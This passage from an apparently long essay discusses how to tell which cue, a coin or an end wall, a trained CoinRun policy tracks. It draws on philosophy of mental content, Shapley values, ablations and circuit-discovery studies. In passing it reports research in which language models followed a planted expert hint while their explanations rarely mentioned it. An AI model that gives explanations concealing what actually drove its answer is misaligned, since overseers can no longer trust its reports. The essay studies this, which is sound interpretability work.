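Suppose that a Parallel network goes to the wall whenever the coin and the wall are on opposite sides. Against a baseline with neither cue, the coin and the wall still get a credit of ½ each. The credits change if the baseline has both cues on the left and the payoff is the probability of going right. Moving only the coin to the right leaves the payoff at 0, because the agent still goes to the wall. Moving only the wall raises the payoff to 1. The coin's credit is therefore 0 and the wall's is 1, with no interaction. We would expect the same result from a policy that had never learned about the coin.

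Both results are correct for the same network. The first means that the coin would attract the agent in a level without a wall, and the second means that the agent would follow the wall if the coin were on the other side. Another Parallel network that preferred the coin would have the same equal split against the empty baseline but the opposite credits against the mirrored one. An equal split therefore doesn't determine which cue the agent follows when the two conflict, just as it doesn't determine whether each cue is enough alone. To predict where the agent will go, a researcher needs the payoffs themselves, from levels with one cue and from levels where the cues conflict.

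## Can training history settle which cue a policy tracks?

Ablations and Shapley values start from the finished network, but we could also look at how training shaped it. If training strengthened a pathway because that pathway led the agent to the coin, then perhaps the pathway tracks the coin, even if a wall without a coin would now activate it too.

Philosophers have developed this idea to explain why a mental state has the content it does, meaning why it is about one thing and not another. One family of theories, called teleosemantics, borrows the notion of function from biology. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only pumping is their function, because pumping helped earlier animals survive and so explains why animals have hearts today. On these theories, a state's content similarly depends on which past effects of that kind of state explain why it still exists.

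### Cat or crumpled paper

A simpler theory, that a state represents whatever causes it, can count mistakes as correct. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, a person glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. Because the paper caused the person's "cat" state, the theory implies that the state means "cat or crumpled paper" and that the person made no mistake. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, a disjunction being an "or" statement. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), any theory of representation has to address it.

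Suppose a unit in a trained policy turns on for a coin and also for an end wall with no coin. We could read the unit as meaning "coin", which makes it wrong when it sends the agent to the bare wall, or as meaning "coin or end wall", which makes it right but not what the designers wanted. The agent behaves the same way on either reading, so we need some other reason to prefer "coin".

Teleosemantics uses a state's history to determine what it means. Crumpled paper played no part in how the person came to have a "cat" state, so the state means "cat" and the person mistook the paper for one. The wall is harder to exclude as the cue the policy tracks, because it was there in every training level.

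### Does training count as the right kind of history?

Fred Dretske's version of the theory relies on learning. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) illustrates it with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. Eating them is rewarding, so the bird comes to peck whenever it is in that state. For Dretske, the state represents red pellets because its correlation with red pellets helped cause the learning.

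Butlin argues that an image classifier trained on labels also meets Dretske's conditions, although nobody would call it an agent. Butlin proposes that an agent must also learn to produce outputs because they help it do well later, as reinforcement learning systems do when they pass credit for a reward back to the earlier actions that made it possible. The CoinRun agents meet this condition.

Nicholas Shea's theory also counts learning from feedback as a source of content, along with natural selection and contributions to a system's own survival (*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, 2025). *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats training as a form of artificial selection in which a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in reducing the loss. It also notes a difference from evolution that will matter for the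 coin and the wall, which is that mutations are random but training adjusts weights toward lower loss.

### What was rewarded and what the network detects

Even philosophers who agree that history determines content disagree about which part of the history matters. Their standard example is a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things, most of which are flies. On Ruth Millikan's theory, the frog's state means "frog food", because the thing had to be food for the snapping to do its job in the cases that explain why frogs still snap. Karen Neander argues that the state means something like "small, dark, moving thing", because that is what the frog's visual system evolved to respond to. The system can't detect nutrition, so selection cannot have favoured it for doing so.

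Paul Pietroski illustrated the difference with a story about imaginary creatures called kimu. A mutation gives some kimu a brain state that responds to red. They like being in this state, so they climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise, which happens to keep them away from predators called snorf. The mutation spreads only because of this protection. On Millikan's theory, the state means "no snorf here", but if we plant a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu will join them. Pietroski concludes that the state represents red. Millikan accepts that it doesn't, and distinguishes the property that a state represents from the property that triggers it.

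A policy that follows only the wall (R = P) is in the kimu's position. The reward in CoinRun comes from reaching the coin, and the wall adds nothing to it. This is also true of Parallel, where both cues guide the agent. The redundancy affects why the agent goes right, but once it has gone right, only the coin determines whether it gets a reward. We can check this by moving the coin in a training level, since the reward moves with it. Going right was therefore rewarded because the coin was there, so on Millikan's theory even a unit that responds only to walls means "coin", while on Neander's theory it means "wall".

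Collier's *Seeing Past Causes* contrasts Neander's theory with probabilistic theories, and these also seem to give different answers here. For Neander, a state represents what it has the function of being caused by, so the wall-following unit represents the wall. On the probabilistic theories, a state represents what it has the function of varying with, so the unit could also represent the coin, because in training it varied perfectly with both.

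David Papineau's theory treats goals separately from beliefs. On his theory, a desire is for the effect that explains why the creature has it. For a learned desire, that effect is whatever rewarded the creature. An agent that follows the wall would then have the goal of reaching the coin and a false belief about where the coin is. This describes the CoinRun agents poorly, because they could see the coin on the screen and still ran on to the end of the level. In earlier work, Papineau also doubted that creatures without separate beliefs and desires have determinate contents, and nobody has shown that these agents have separate beliefs and desires.

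The choice between Millikan and Neander partly depends on what we want the content for. Carolyn Price defends Millikan's reading of the kimu because avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red. Neander replies that scientists who study perception want to explain what an animal can detect. Detection is clearly more useful for predicting what an agent will do when the coin is no longer at the wall. "Coin" describes what the designers rewarded, and an agent can keep earning that reward without detecting a coin.

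### Selection of and selection for

In *Against Darwinism*, Fodor argues that selection cannot distinguish properties that always occur together. If all the flies near a pond are black dots and all the black dots are flies, frogs that snap at flies and frogs that snap at black dots catch the same prey and do equally well. He concludes that no history of selection can determine which of the two a frog is snapping at.

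The argument depends on a distinction between selection *of* a thing and selection *for* a property. If you select elephants, and elephants live in Africa, you have selected things that live in Africa, but you probably didn't select them for living there. According to Fodor, a claim about selection for a property is partly a claim about what would have happened in different circumstances. If frogs were selected for snapping at flies, then frogs that snap at black dots would not have prospered had the dots been pellets.

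Fodor can think of only two things that could make such a claim true. One is the intention of whoever does the selecting. If Granny breeds zinnias to sell at the market, she selects for market value, even if the zinnias that sell best also have the most elaborate roots. The other is a law of nature about which traits win. Evolution has no intentions, and Fodor doubts such laws exist, because whether a trait helps an animal depends so much on its surroundings.

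People select trained policies with a goal in mind, as Granny selected her plants, whereas no one selected frogs that way. The designers of a coin-collecting agent want it to collect coins, and they reject agents that don't. But their intentions explain only why they kept certain agents. They don't make a network respond to coins, just as Granny's intentions don't make the plants she kept respond to market prices.

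Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, replies to a later version of the argument that Fodor wrote with Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini. For Sober, selection for a trait just means that the trait causes organisms to reproduce more successfully. Hearts that pump also thump, but only the pumping keeps the animal alive, so two traits that always occur together need not be equally good causes.

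Sober's illustration is a toy containing balls of three sizes, each size a different colour, and discs with holes that get smaller towards the bottom. Shaking the toy sends the small green balls to the bottom and leaves the big red ones at the top. The toy selects green balls, but it selects for small size, because the holes interact with size and not with colour. Fodor concedes in a footnote to *Against Darwinism* that how a sorting device works can settle what it sorts for, without any intentions or laws of selection.

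Experiments can reveal the same facts in living things. If two genes always occur together, Sober suggests disabling each one alone and then both, and seeing how the organisms fare. Redundant genes require the third experiment, since disabling either one alone would do no harm. Sober mentions overdetermination only in passing, as a possible problem for the idea that an effect would not have happened without its cause. But the reply to Fodor requires that one property causes the outcome while the other merely accompanies it, as colour does in the toy, whereas in Parallel both cues cause the outcome.

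### What the learning rule strengthens

Researchers can inspect the learning rule as easily as Sober's toy. Suppose a simple policy gives weight a to the coin unit A and weight b to the wall unit B, and goes right with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^−z), where z = aA + bB.

If both cues are to the right and going right earns a reward of 1, the expected reward is p. Training changes each weight in proportion to how much a small increase in that weight would raise the expected reward:

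- for a, p(1 − p)A
- for b, p(1 − p)B

In the training levels with both cues to the right, A = B = 1, so both weights get the same update. The coin produces the reward, but this doesn't favor its weight, because the reward strengthens every weight whose unit was on. If both weights start at 0, they grow together. When each reaches 3, the agent goes right 99.8% of the time with both cues and 95.3% of the time with either one alone, so the policy behaves much like Parallel.

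This answers Fodor, but it doesn't identify a single cue. There is a fact about which detectors training strengthened, and for this policy it strengthened both, for the same reason. The policy is like a version of Sober's toy with one set of discs that stops big balls and another that stops red ones.

The order of learning can affect how much training strengthens each pathway. If the coin pathway already earns nearly all the reward when the wall unit first appears, training strengthens the wall pathway very little, as in gradient starvation. Two networks can therefore both contain a coin pathway and a wall pathway even though training built both pathways in one network and, in the other, built the coin pathway and did little to the wall pathway. Researchers can distinguish these histories if they save copies of the network during training, an option that biologists who study frogs don't have.

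Backup's wall unit turns on only when there is a wall and no coin, a combination that no training level has. B is 0 throughout training, so the update to b is always 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nothing can undergo selection for doing something unless it, or something of its type, actually did it. So training did not select the wall pathway, in its present form, for anything. The pathway might be left over from the network's random starting weights or be a side effect of changes elsewhere.

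Alternatively, the same finished network could have arisen if the wall pathway came first and earned rewards before the coin pathway developed and shut it off. The wall pathway would then resemble a penguin's flippers, which evolved from wings whose function was flight. On some theories, functions depend only on recent selection, so the wall pathway would have lost its function when it was shut off, but on others it could have kept that function.

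The table shows what Neander's and Millikan's theories imply for four policies, assuming that Parallel's two pathways grew together and that Backup's wall unit was off throughout training.

| Policy | What its units mean on Neander's theory | What its units mean on Millikan's theory | Goes to a wall with no coin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | A: coin | A: coin | no |
| Wall only | B: wall | B: coin | yes |
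| Parallel | A: coin; B: wall | A: coin; B: coin | yes |
| Backup | A: coin; B: nothing | A: coin; B: nothing | yes |

Both theories imply that Backup represents only the coin, just as Single does, yet the two policies behave differently in a level with a wall and no coin. Halpern's definition also made the coin the only cause in Backup when both cues are present, but that claim was about a single event. The two theories describe what the policy tracks in general, and they leave out a working pathway because training never used it. An agent could have such a pathway and behave perfectly until it reached a level without a coin.

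### Two histories, one network

On Millikan's theory, identical networks can also have different contents if their training histories differ. If the designers had rewarded the agent for reaching the square beside the end wall instead of for touching the coin, every reward and every update would have been the same, because the coin was on that square in every training level. With the same random seed, the two training runs would produce the same weights. On her theory, though, the coin explains why going right was rewarded in one run and the square explains it in the other.

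Defenders of teleosemantics accept results like this. The usual example is Swampman, an exact replica of the philosopher Donald Davidson that forms by chance in a swamp. Swampman would talk just as Davidson did, but on the standard theories Swampman's brain states mean nothing because they have no history. Millikan and Neander respond that our intuitions about such a case may be wrong. People once found it natural to think there could be water without H₂O.

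They may be right about content, but the two agents will act the same in every level anyone builds, so the difference between "coin" and "the square beside the wall" cannot help predict what either agent will do.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* draws a similar distinction between what a system's training depended on and what we take the system to represent. It argues from the selection history of language models that they first learn to represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning then shifts these representations towards human beliefs as expressed in text and in annotators' judgments. It does not conclude that the models are incompetent about the world, just as an agent that follows walls can be very good at finding coins that are next to walls.

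### The case for "coin or wall"

If both pathways work, we could say that the policy tracks "coin or wall". This description matches the behaviour of Parallel and Backup in all four combinations of the cues. Both agents go to a wall with no coin, which "coin" failed to predict for Backup. The description also avoids having to decide whether the reward's history matters more than the detectors' history.

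Some bacteria that cannot tolerate oxygen contain tiny magnets that guide them down to oxygen-free mud. We could say that the magnets indicate the mud or that they indicate magnetic north. Dretske saw that a second way to detect the mud would not settle what the bacteria's internal state means. Suppose they could also find the mud with light sensors. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the state that sends them down could still mean "magnetic north or reduced light" rather than "mud". The same problem arises for Parallel, which has a coin detector and a wall detector.

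For a while, Dretske required that a creature be able to keep learning new ways to detect the same thing. There is then no complete list of cues for the state to mean, so it must mean the thing itself. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, when the list becomes complete. For a policy, the list is complete when the designers freeze the weights, which they usually do before testing the agent on new levels. We would have more reason to say that an agent tracks coins if it kept learning after deployment and picked up new ways to detect them as old ones failed.

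A more appealing version replaces the disjunction with one property that the two cues share. Manolo Martínez argues that the frog's state represents the natural kind that explains why being small, dark, moving and nutritious so often go together, so its content is something like "fly". The coin and the wall go together because the rule that generates the levels puts both at the end, so perhaps the policy tracks "where the level ends". This single, sensible goal would explain why the agent treats the coin and the wall as interchangeable.

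Nicholas Agar instead combines the properties, so that the frog's state means "small, dark, moving frog food". The equivalent for a policy is "coin next to a wall". With that content, Parallel would be in error whenever it followed only one cue, although it does so reliably. It suits Joint better, because Joint moves right only when both cues are present.

### What the disjunction costs

"Coin or wall" fits the table, but it may not correspond to anything the network represents. In Parallel, A carries the coin and B carries the wall. They combine only in R, the tendency to go right, so no earlier part of the network represents the disjunction. A different network with an identical table could have a unit that detects either cue and then drives the action, and the disjunction would describe that unit well.

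An ablation experiment could tell the two networks apart. In the second network, a unit before the action should take the same value whether the level contains only a coin or only a wall, and ablating it should stop the agent in both kinds of level. In Parallel, ablating A stops the agent only when the coin is alone, and ablating B stops it only when the wall is alone. Finding a shared unit would not settle whether "coin or wall" or "where the level ends" better describes what it detects. Researchers would need to test that on a level that ends without either cue.

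"Where the level ends" does not fit well with the behavior of the real CoinRun agents. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, the agents ran straight through it, but an agent that tracked the end of the level should have stopped or turned back there. We could change the shared property to "the right-hand side", but then we would be choosing the content to fit each new result.

The plain disjunction can also grow without limit. If we discover that the agent also runs to gold-coloured rocks, we can add "or gold rock", and no behaviour would ever count as a mistake. The simple causal theory has the same problem, since it includes the crumpled paper in the meaning of "cat". A list of what triggers the agent's behaviour is useful even without a notion of error, but it gives no guidance about untested cues, which a claim about tracking should provide.

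The content "coin or wall" also doesn't determine which way the agent will go when the coin and the wall are on opposite sides, since each direction leads to one of them. Adding a preference, as in "coin, or wall if there is no coin", helps only after someone has tested the agent in such a level.

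## Is the answer fixed by the network or by the analyst's choices?

We now have several answers about the same policies. The removal test identifies neither cue in Parallel, Shapley values give each cue half of the credit, and theories of content differ on what the wall pathway means. Some of these answers may be wrong about the network. Others may be right answers to different questions, in which case the analyst's choice of question partly determines the result.

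### Four rival answers

One view is that each action has a single actual cause, which researchers would find if they modelled the whole network, so a tie between cues usually means that their model left something out. Backup supports this view best, because the tie disappears once the model includes the wall unit. *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) defines causes for the drawings of on-off units that philosophers use to discuss preemption. Its test is to remove the candidate cause while still blocking whatever that cause was blocking. In Backup, this definition identifies the coin as the cause, as Halpern's does.

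Parallel is the hard case because seeing the whole network doesn't settle which cue it tracks. Its two halves are interchangeable, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves, for its version of the circuit, that no preference that treats the halves alike can choose between them. We could choose the coin because the designers meant the agent to follow it, but that choice would rest on their intentions rather than on the network. Real networks are never perfectly symmetric, but a slightly stronger coin pathway would not make the wall pathway idle.

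Others would say that the policy tracks both cues and that each gets a share of the credit. This works best when the cues' effects are additive, as they are in Sum. Effects in real networks are sometimes close to additive. When Yavuz patched groups of neurons, a scaled sum of the single-neuron effects fitted the results with a typical R² between 0.84 and 0.90 in the three models. But as we saw, the cues get equal shares in both Parallel and Joint, so shares cannot distinguish those two cases.

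The question may also be incomplete until someone specifies a range of interventions. Neither cue matters to Parallel when we remove one at a time, but both matter when we add one at a time. These results don't conflict, because they come from different interventions. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings, only one of them magnetized, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. The answer would then depend on the interventions chosen but still be objective, just as a car's fuel economy differs between city and motorway but can be measured in both.

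The most deflationary view is that there is no fact beyond the full pattern of responses. Once we know what Parallel does under every setting of its cues and units, "each cue is a cause" and "only the pair is the cause" lead to the same predictions. On this view, "coin or wall" only summarizes some of the responses. The pattern includes responses to interventions inside the network, so the view doesn't reduce a policy to its behaviour and still distinguishes Parallel from Backup.

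This last view seems right about the toy policies, where we can write down every response. It is less satisfying for a real agent, because most of its responses are unknown. People who say that an agent tracks the coin are usually predicting what it will do in levels that nobody has tried. We can't get that prediction from a table of past results without a reason to extend it to new levels, and the choice of variables is often that reason.

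### Which variables to include

In Backup, we have good reason to include B because it is a real unit in the network that we can record and set, and because leaving it out changes the verdict, as we saw.

The choice is harder when no single unit corresponds to a cue, as with the eleven cheese channels in the maze agent. Researchers then need a map from activations to variables such as "coin to the right", and a match can come from the map rather than the network. Under causal abstraction, a network implements an algorithm if interventions on the two have matching effects. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the maps can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm that gives the same outputs. All five toy policies give the same outputs on the training levels, so a flexible enough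 map could match one network to all five on those levels.

They also tried this on language models with random weights, using the Mary-and-John task. With flexible maps, swapping activations between runs changed the models' answers as the algorithm predicted 100% of the time, although the models had learned nothing.

Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues object that nobody has a principled reason for that limit, since networks may encode some information non-linearly. But their results suggest a partial remedy, because simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as training went on. If a simple map can recover a coin variable from the trained network but not from a copy with random weights, training probably produced the structure that the map recovers.

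Even with sensible maps, the variables depend on how much detail the analyst wants. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that any circuit is a perfectly faithful but useless interpretation of itself, and that the same circuit has different interpretations at different levels of abstraction.

### Which alternatives to consider

The result of a test can depend heavily on which alternatives it compares with what happened. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, an online post, describes a model with two inputs that are always equal, only one of which affects the output. A simplified model in which the wrong input determines the output still passes the usual test for causal abstraction.

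In our terms, the network is Single and the simplified model has the wall driving the action. The two match as long as T = P in every permitted level. If we permit a level with the coin on the right and the wall on the left, the simplified model predicts the wrong action. A commenter suggested keeping the simplified model and adding the condition that the two inputs are equal. The post's author replied that this would make the predictions correct but would not make the model a good explanation of the mechanism.

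The author's reply seems right, because Single has a definite response to the separated level even if training never included such a level, and that response depends only on the coin. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a more general reason to allow many alternatives. If at least one explanation answers every question exactly, asking more questions can only eliminate rival explanations.

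But the network doesn't determine which unfamiliar levels are worth testing. It has a definite response to a screen of random colours, just as it does to a level where the coin has moved. We care more about levels where the coin has moved because the agent might meet them, and whether it might depends on where the designers plan to use it.

### What replaces a removed cue

No activation value inherently means "absent", so an analyst who deletes part of a network has to choose what replaces it. The dispute over baselines for Shapley values is one form of this problem. The choice can change a circuit's size several-fold. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen and colleagues ran the ACDC algorithm on GPT-2 with the same cut-off but different replacements for deleted connections. The circuits averaged about 353 connections when the replacements came from another input and about 2,195 when they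 were zeros.

In Yavuz's capital-city task, the neurons had a typical magnitude of 2.53 and typically varied by only 0.12 around their average across questions. Setting them to zero therefore put them far outside their normal range, which is a good reason to prefer replacement values that the network produces.

Realistic activations can still disrupt the network for reasons unrelated to the cue. In Yavuz's Lion King experiments, copying in activations from an unrelated question instead of the one about Simba still removed about 85% to 92% of the original answer's lead. Much of the effect therefore came from disturbing the neurons rather than from supplying "Simba".

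*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes a control for this. Language models answered multiple-choice questions after reading that an expert favoured a particular wrong option. The hint made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations rarely mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh tested whether the models still used the hint while writing the explanation. In one model, a direction in the activations predicted the hint with R² = 0.95, and editing it had a larger effect than editing a random direction of similar geometry. But editing a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled hints produced 61% to 76% of the original direction's effect. For the coin, the equivalent control would be to fit a direction to shuffled coin positions and check that editing it has a much smaller effect than editing the direction fitted to the real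 positions.

### How finely to divide the network

If we treat Parallel's units A and B as one block, the redundancy disappears, because ablating the block stops the agent. So whether the network is overdetermined depends partly on how we group its units.

Merging these two units into a block would hide which one carries which cue, since they respond differently when one cue appears without the other. *Causes in neuron diagrams* merges a unit into the one before it if the unit has one connection in and one out and the two are always on or off together. Merging these relay units loses nothing that matters for the cues. We should therefore divide the network finely enough to separate its responses to the cues, and for this purpose we have no reason to divide it further.

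Researchers rarely know in advance how finely to divide a network into components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of large components were consistent across examples of the same task but overlapped heavily between tasks. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to a task but varied from example to example.

How we test a circuit can matter as much as how we divide it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared a test that kept only a circuit's connections with one that kept every outgoing connection from the components where those connections start. The looser test raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Only the stricter test checks an explanation that names particular connections.

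The analyst also has to choose a cut-off for success. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the smallest number of attention heads that carried the answer in the Mary-and-John task. Five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed all needed two heads at one cut-off. When the cut-off was a 95% success rate, some needed two and others three.

But the network matters too. The researchers also trained 30 small recurrent networks to report whether a sequence contained an odd number of ones, and all 30 became perfectly accurate. With the same test and the same 90% cut-off, the smallest group of hidden units that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The analyst's choices were identical, so these differences came from the networks.

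### One action or the whole policy

"Which cue made the agent go right just now?" and "Which cue does this policy follow?" can have different answers, as we saw with Backup. Neither question is more correct, but the answer to one is weak evidence about the other.

Language models show the same gap. Yavuz selected neurons using one phrasing of a question and found that they had similar effects on rephrasings but much weaker effects on other questions of the same kind. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that models use different circuits for different templates of one task. A circuit found for the whole task may therefore be a mixture that the model does not run on any single prompt.

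Averaging can also make a component look indispensable. Chen and colleagues found three connections that were enough on their own to complete 86.7% of the Mary-and-John sentences correctly. When they searched for circuits without these connections, accuracy fell to about 52%, close to guessing. But when they separated the sentences by whether the right name comes first or second, they found good circuits without the three connections for each type. The connections seemed essential only when one circuit had to handle both types. Likewise, an agent could seem to need a wall pathway when all levels are analyzed together, even if each kind of level has some other pathway that would be enough.

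### How many explanations fit one network

Researchers might agree on all of these choices and still find several explanations that fit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) tested this on networks small enough to search thoroughly. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

Of all the network's subnetworks, 85 still computed XOR with the rest removed. On average, the units in each could be read as logic gates in about 536 ways consistent with their activations, which gives roughly 45,500 explanations in total.

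They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and searching the network for groups of units that could hold its intermediate results. They tested two algorithms for XOR, "at least one input, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first". A match counted as perfect only if swapping activations between runs always changed the output as it would in the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

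As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from subnetworks, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. These medians exclude networks where the search found none. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one interpretation of a subnetwork. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the decrease stopped at about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

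These numbers overstate how ambiguous the networks are. Testing a subnetwork alone is a weak test, since either pathway in Parallel would pass it. It is harder to dismiss the finding that two different algorithms passed a test that intervened inside the network. But that search accepted any working mapping from activations to logical values, and Sutter and colleagues show that this freedom can make such a test too easy to pass. The network's arithmetic is fully determined, but the experiment shows that common standards for explaining it are too weak to pick out one description.

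Méloux and colleagues discuss two responses. One is to accept several explanations at once, which works if explanations only have to help people predict and control a network. The other is to set stricter standards that pick out a single explanation. Preferring the smallest circuit is not enough, because very different circuits can be equally small. They suggest requiring an explanation to justify whatever it leaves out. This would rule out an explanation of Parallel that named only A, because nothing could justify ignoring B.

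Finding many circuits also doesn't show that a model has many mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted 75 circuits for copying repeated text from five language models, varying only how common the words were. The circuits looked different for common and rare words, but connections found with one group of words also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a shared core kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The paper concludes that the search had sampled several versions of one computation. To check that their methods could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to copy from the text or answer from memory, depending on a cue. Six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the methods detected this in all six.

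### Stating the question, or testing what works

Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers should state the causal quantity that an interpretability claim estimates, the interventions that define it, and the alternatives the evidence cannot rule out. "The policy tracks the coin" could mean that a probe can read the coin's position, that moving the coin changes the action on average, or that moving it would have changed the action in one particular level. Each meaning requires different evidence. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the method established.

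They are partly answering a pragmatic view that they attribute to Nanda and colleagues (2025). It holds that researchers should choose measurable tasks where success would help with an ultimate goal, and judge interpretability by results on those tasks. For the coin agent, a pragmatist might not care which cue the agent tracks as long as a method reliably predicts or prevents failures. This view is an attractive response to the many explanations that Méloux and colleagues found, because it makes choosing among them unnecessary.

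Joshi and colleagues reply that success on the chosen task carries over to the real goal only if it rules out internal explanations that would succeed on the task but fail at the goal. In CoinRun, reaching the end of the level perfectly matched reaching the coin until someone moved the coin, and a method for interpreting agents could fail in the same way. The pragmatist can answer by testing the method on levels where the coin is not at the end. But choosing those levels requires knowing which explanations to separate, so the two sides differ less in practice than they seem to.

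### Unable to find out, or nothing to find

He et al. give an exact condition for when experiments can establish a claim. It depends on D*, the average evidence that each run provides, under the best choice of experiments, against the most similar network for which the claim is false. If D* is zero, no number of runs can establish the claim reliably. If D* is positive, establishing it with an error rate of α takes at least log(1/α)/D* runs on average. For an error rate of 5% and a D* of 0.1, the minimum is about 30 runs.

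Two small networks, one built to work through a loop and the other through a one-way chain, respond identically to every input, so experiments that set only the input and read only the output can't tell them apart. Recording one internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 runs. Parallel and Backup are a simpler case, since D* for telling them apart by their behaviour is zero until we intervene on the units or record B. The network already determined what B was doing, but we couldn't find it out from behaviour alone.

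Some facts take many runs to establish even with full access to the network. Testing whether a pair of heads carries the answer often enough to pass a cut-off takes about four times as many runs if the gap between the pair's success rate and the cut-off halves. Still, He and colleagues certified 220 of 223 specific claims about circuits in language models of up to 7.6 billion parameters, so such questions can be answered even in large networks if the claims are precise enough to test.

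A failed test also doesn't show that the effect is absent. When a test fails, Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the effect is "not established", because the network might use the cue through units or at strengths that the test didn't cover.

"Is it the coin or the wall that moves Parallel?" is a different sort of question. Better instruments would not help answer it, because it wrongly assumes that one of the cues must be the answer. Better instruments also would not settle whether to call each cue a cause or only the pair. Someone studying a real agent often can't tell at first whether they are missing a fact. They were if the answer changes when they gain access to more of the network, but probably not if it changes only when they change the definition and every measurement stays the same.

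### What to report instead of one cue

For two cues, the most useful report is the full set of responses, which can be short. The table summarizes the toy policies, again with units A = T and B = P in Sum and Joint.

| Policy | Smallest sets of cues that send the agent right | Smallest sets whose removal stops it | Units on when both cues are present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | the coin | the coin | A |
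| Parallel | the coin; the wall | both together | A, B |
| Backup | the coin; the wall | both together | A |
| Sum | depends on the threshold | depends on the threshold | A, B |
| Joint | both together | the coin; the wall | A, B |

The two middle columns give the same information in different forms. Hadad and colleagues prove that the smallest working circuit is the smallest set that contains at least one member of every blocking set, as long as adding components never breaks a working circuit. In Parallel, the only minimal blocking set is the pair of cues, so one cue is enough. In Joint, each cue is a blocking set by itself, so a working set needs both. Researchers can therefore measure whichever is easier and derive the other. The last column is needed to distinguish Parallel from Backup, because their middle columns are identical.

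For Sum, and for most real networks, the report should also include the size of each effect in each context. According to *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026), a full description of one path among k consists of its effect in all 2ᵏ⁻¹ combinations of the others, and the Shapley value is the average of these effects. Two cues have only two contexts each, so there is little reason to report only the average. The number of contexts rises to 512 for each path when there are ten.

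Yavuz's exhaustive tests show what such a report can add. Twelve neurons together changed "Scar" to "Simba", but as few as four of them were enough in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. Across all the questions where the full group changed the answer, the smallest sufficient set ranged from one neuron to eight. A list of pairwise interactions would have been almost empty, because only 22 of 2,112 pairs had a joint effect that clearly differed from the sum of their separate effects. But the full groups' effects were smaller than what their neurons' effects would add up to, so the overlap was probably spread over many interactions too small to detect individually.

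Small removal sets can be just as informative. Removing any one of the three connections that Chen and colleagues found left GPT-2 at least 99.8% accurate, but removing any two cut accuracy to about 31%. Single removals alone would not have revealed any of the three connections.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting both explanations when the evidence doesn't distinguish between them. A researcher who has only tested whether each half of Parallel works alone can accurately report that either pathway is enough and that the data fit an explanation naming A, B or both.

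The table in such a report doesn't cover levels where the cues conflict. If each cue can be on the left, on the right or missing, there are nine kinds of level instead of four, and the outcome of a conflict may also depend on distance, as it did for the maze agent. The report also covers only the cues that someone thought to list. For example, a table of colour and shape would have missed the yellow line's two channels.

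Complete reports also become hard to use. People can keep track of only a few interacting parts at once, so someone deciding whether to deploy an agent will want a summary. "Goes to the coin if there is one, and otherwise to the wall" is a reasonable summary if experiments have tested both halves of it, including levels where the coin and the wall are on opposite sides. "Tracks the coin" is shorter, but it leaves out that the agent goes to the wall when there is no coin, which would surprise its designers.
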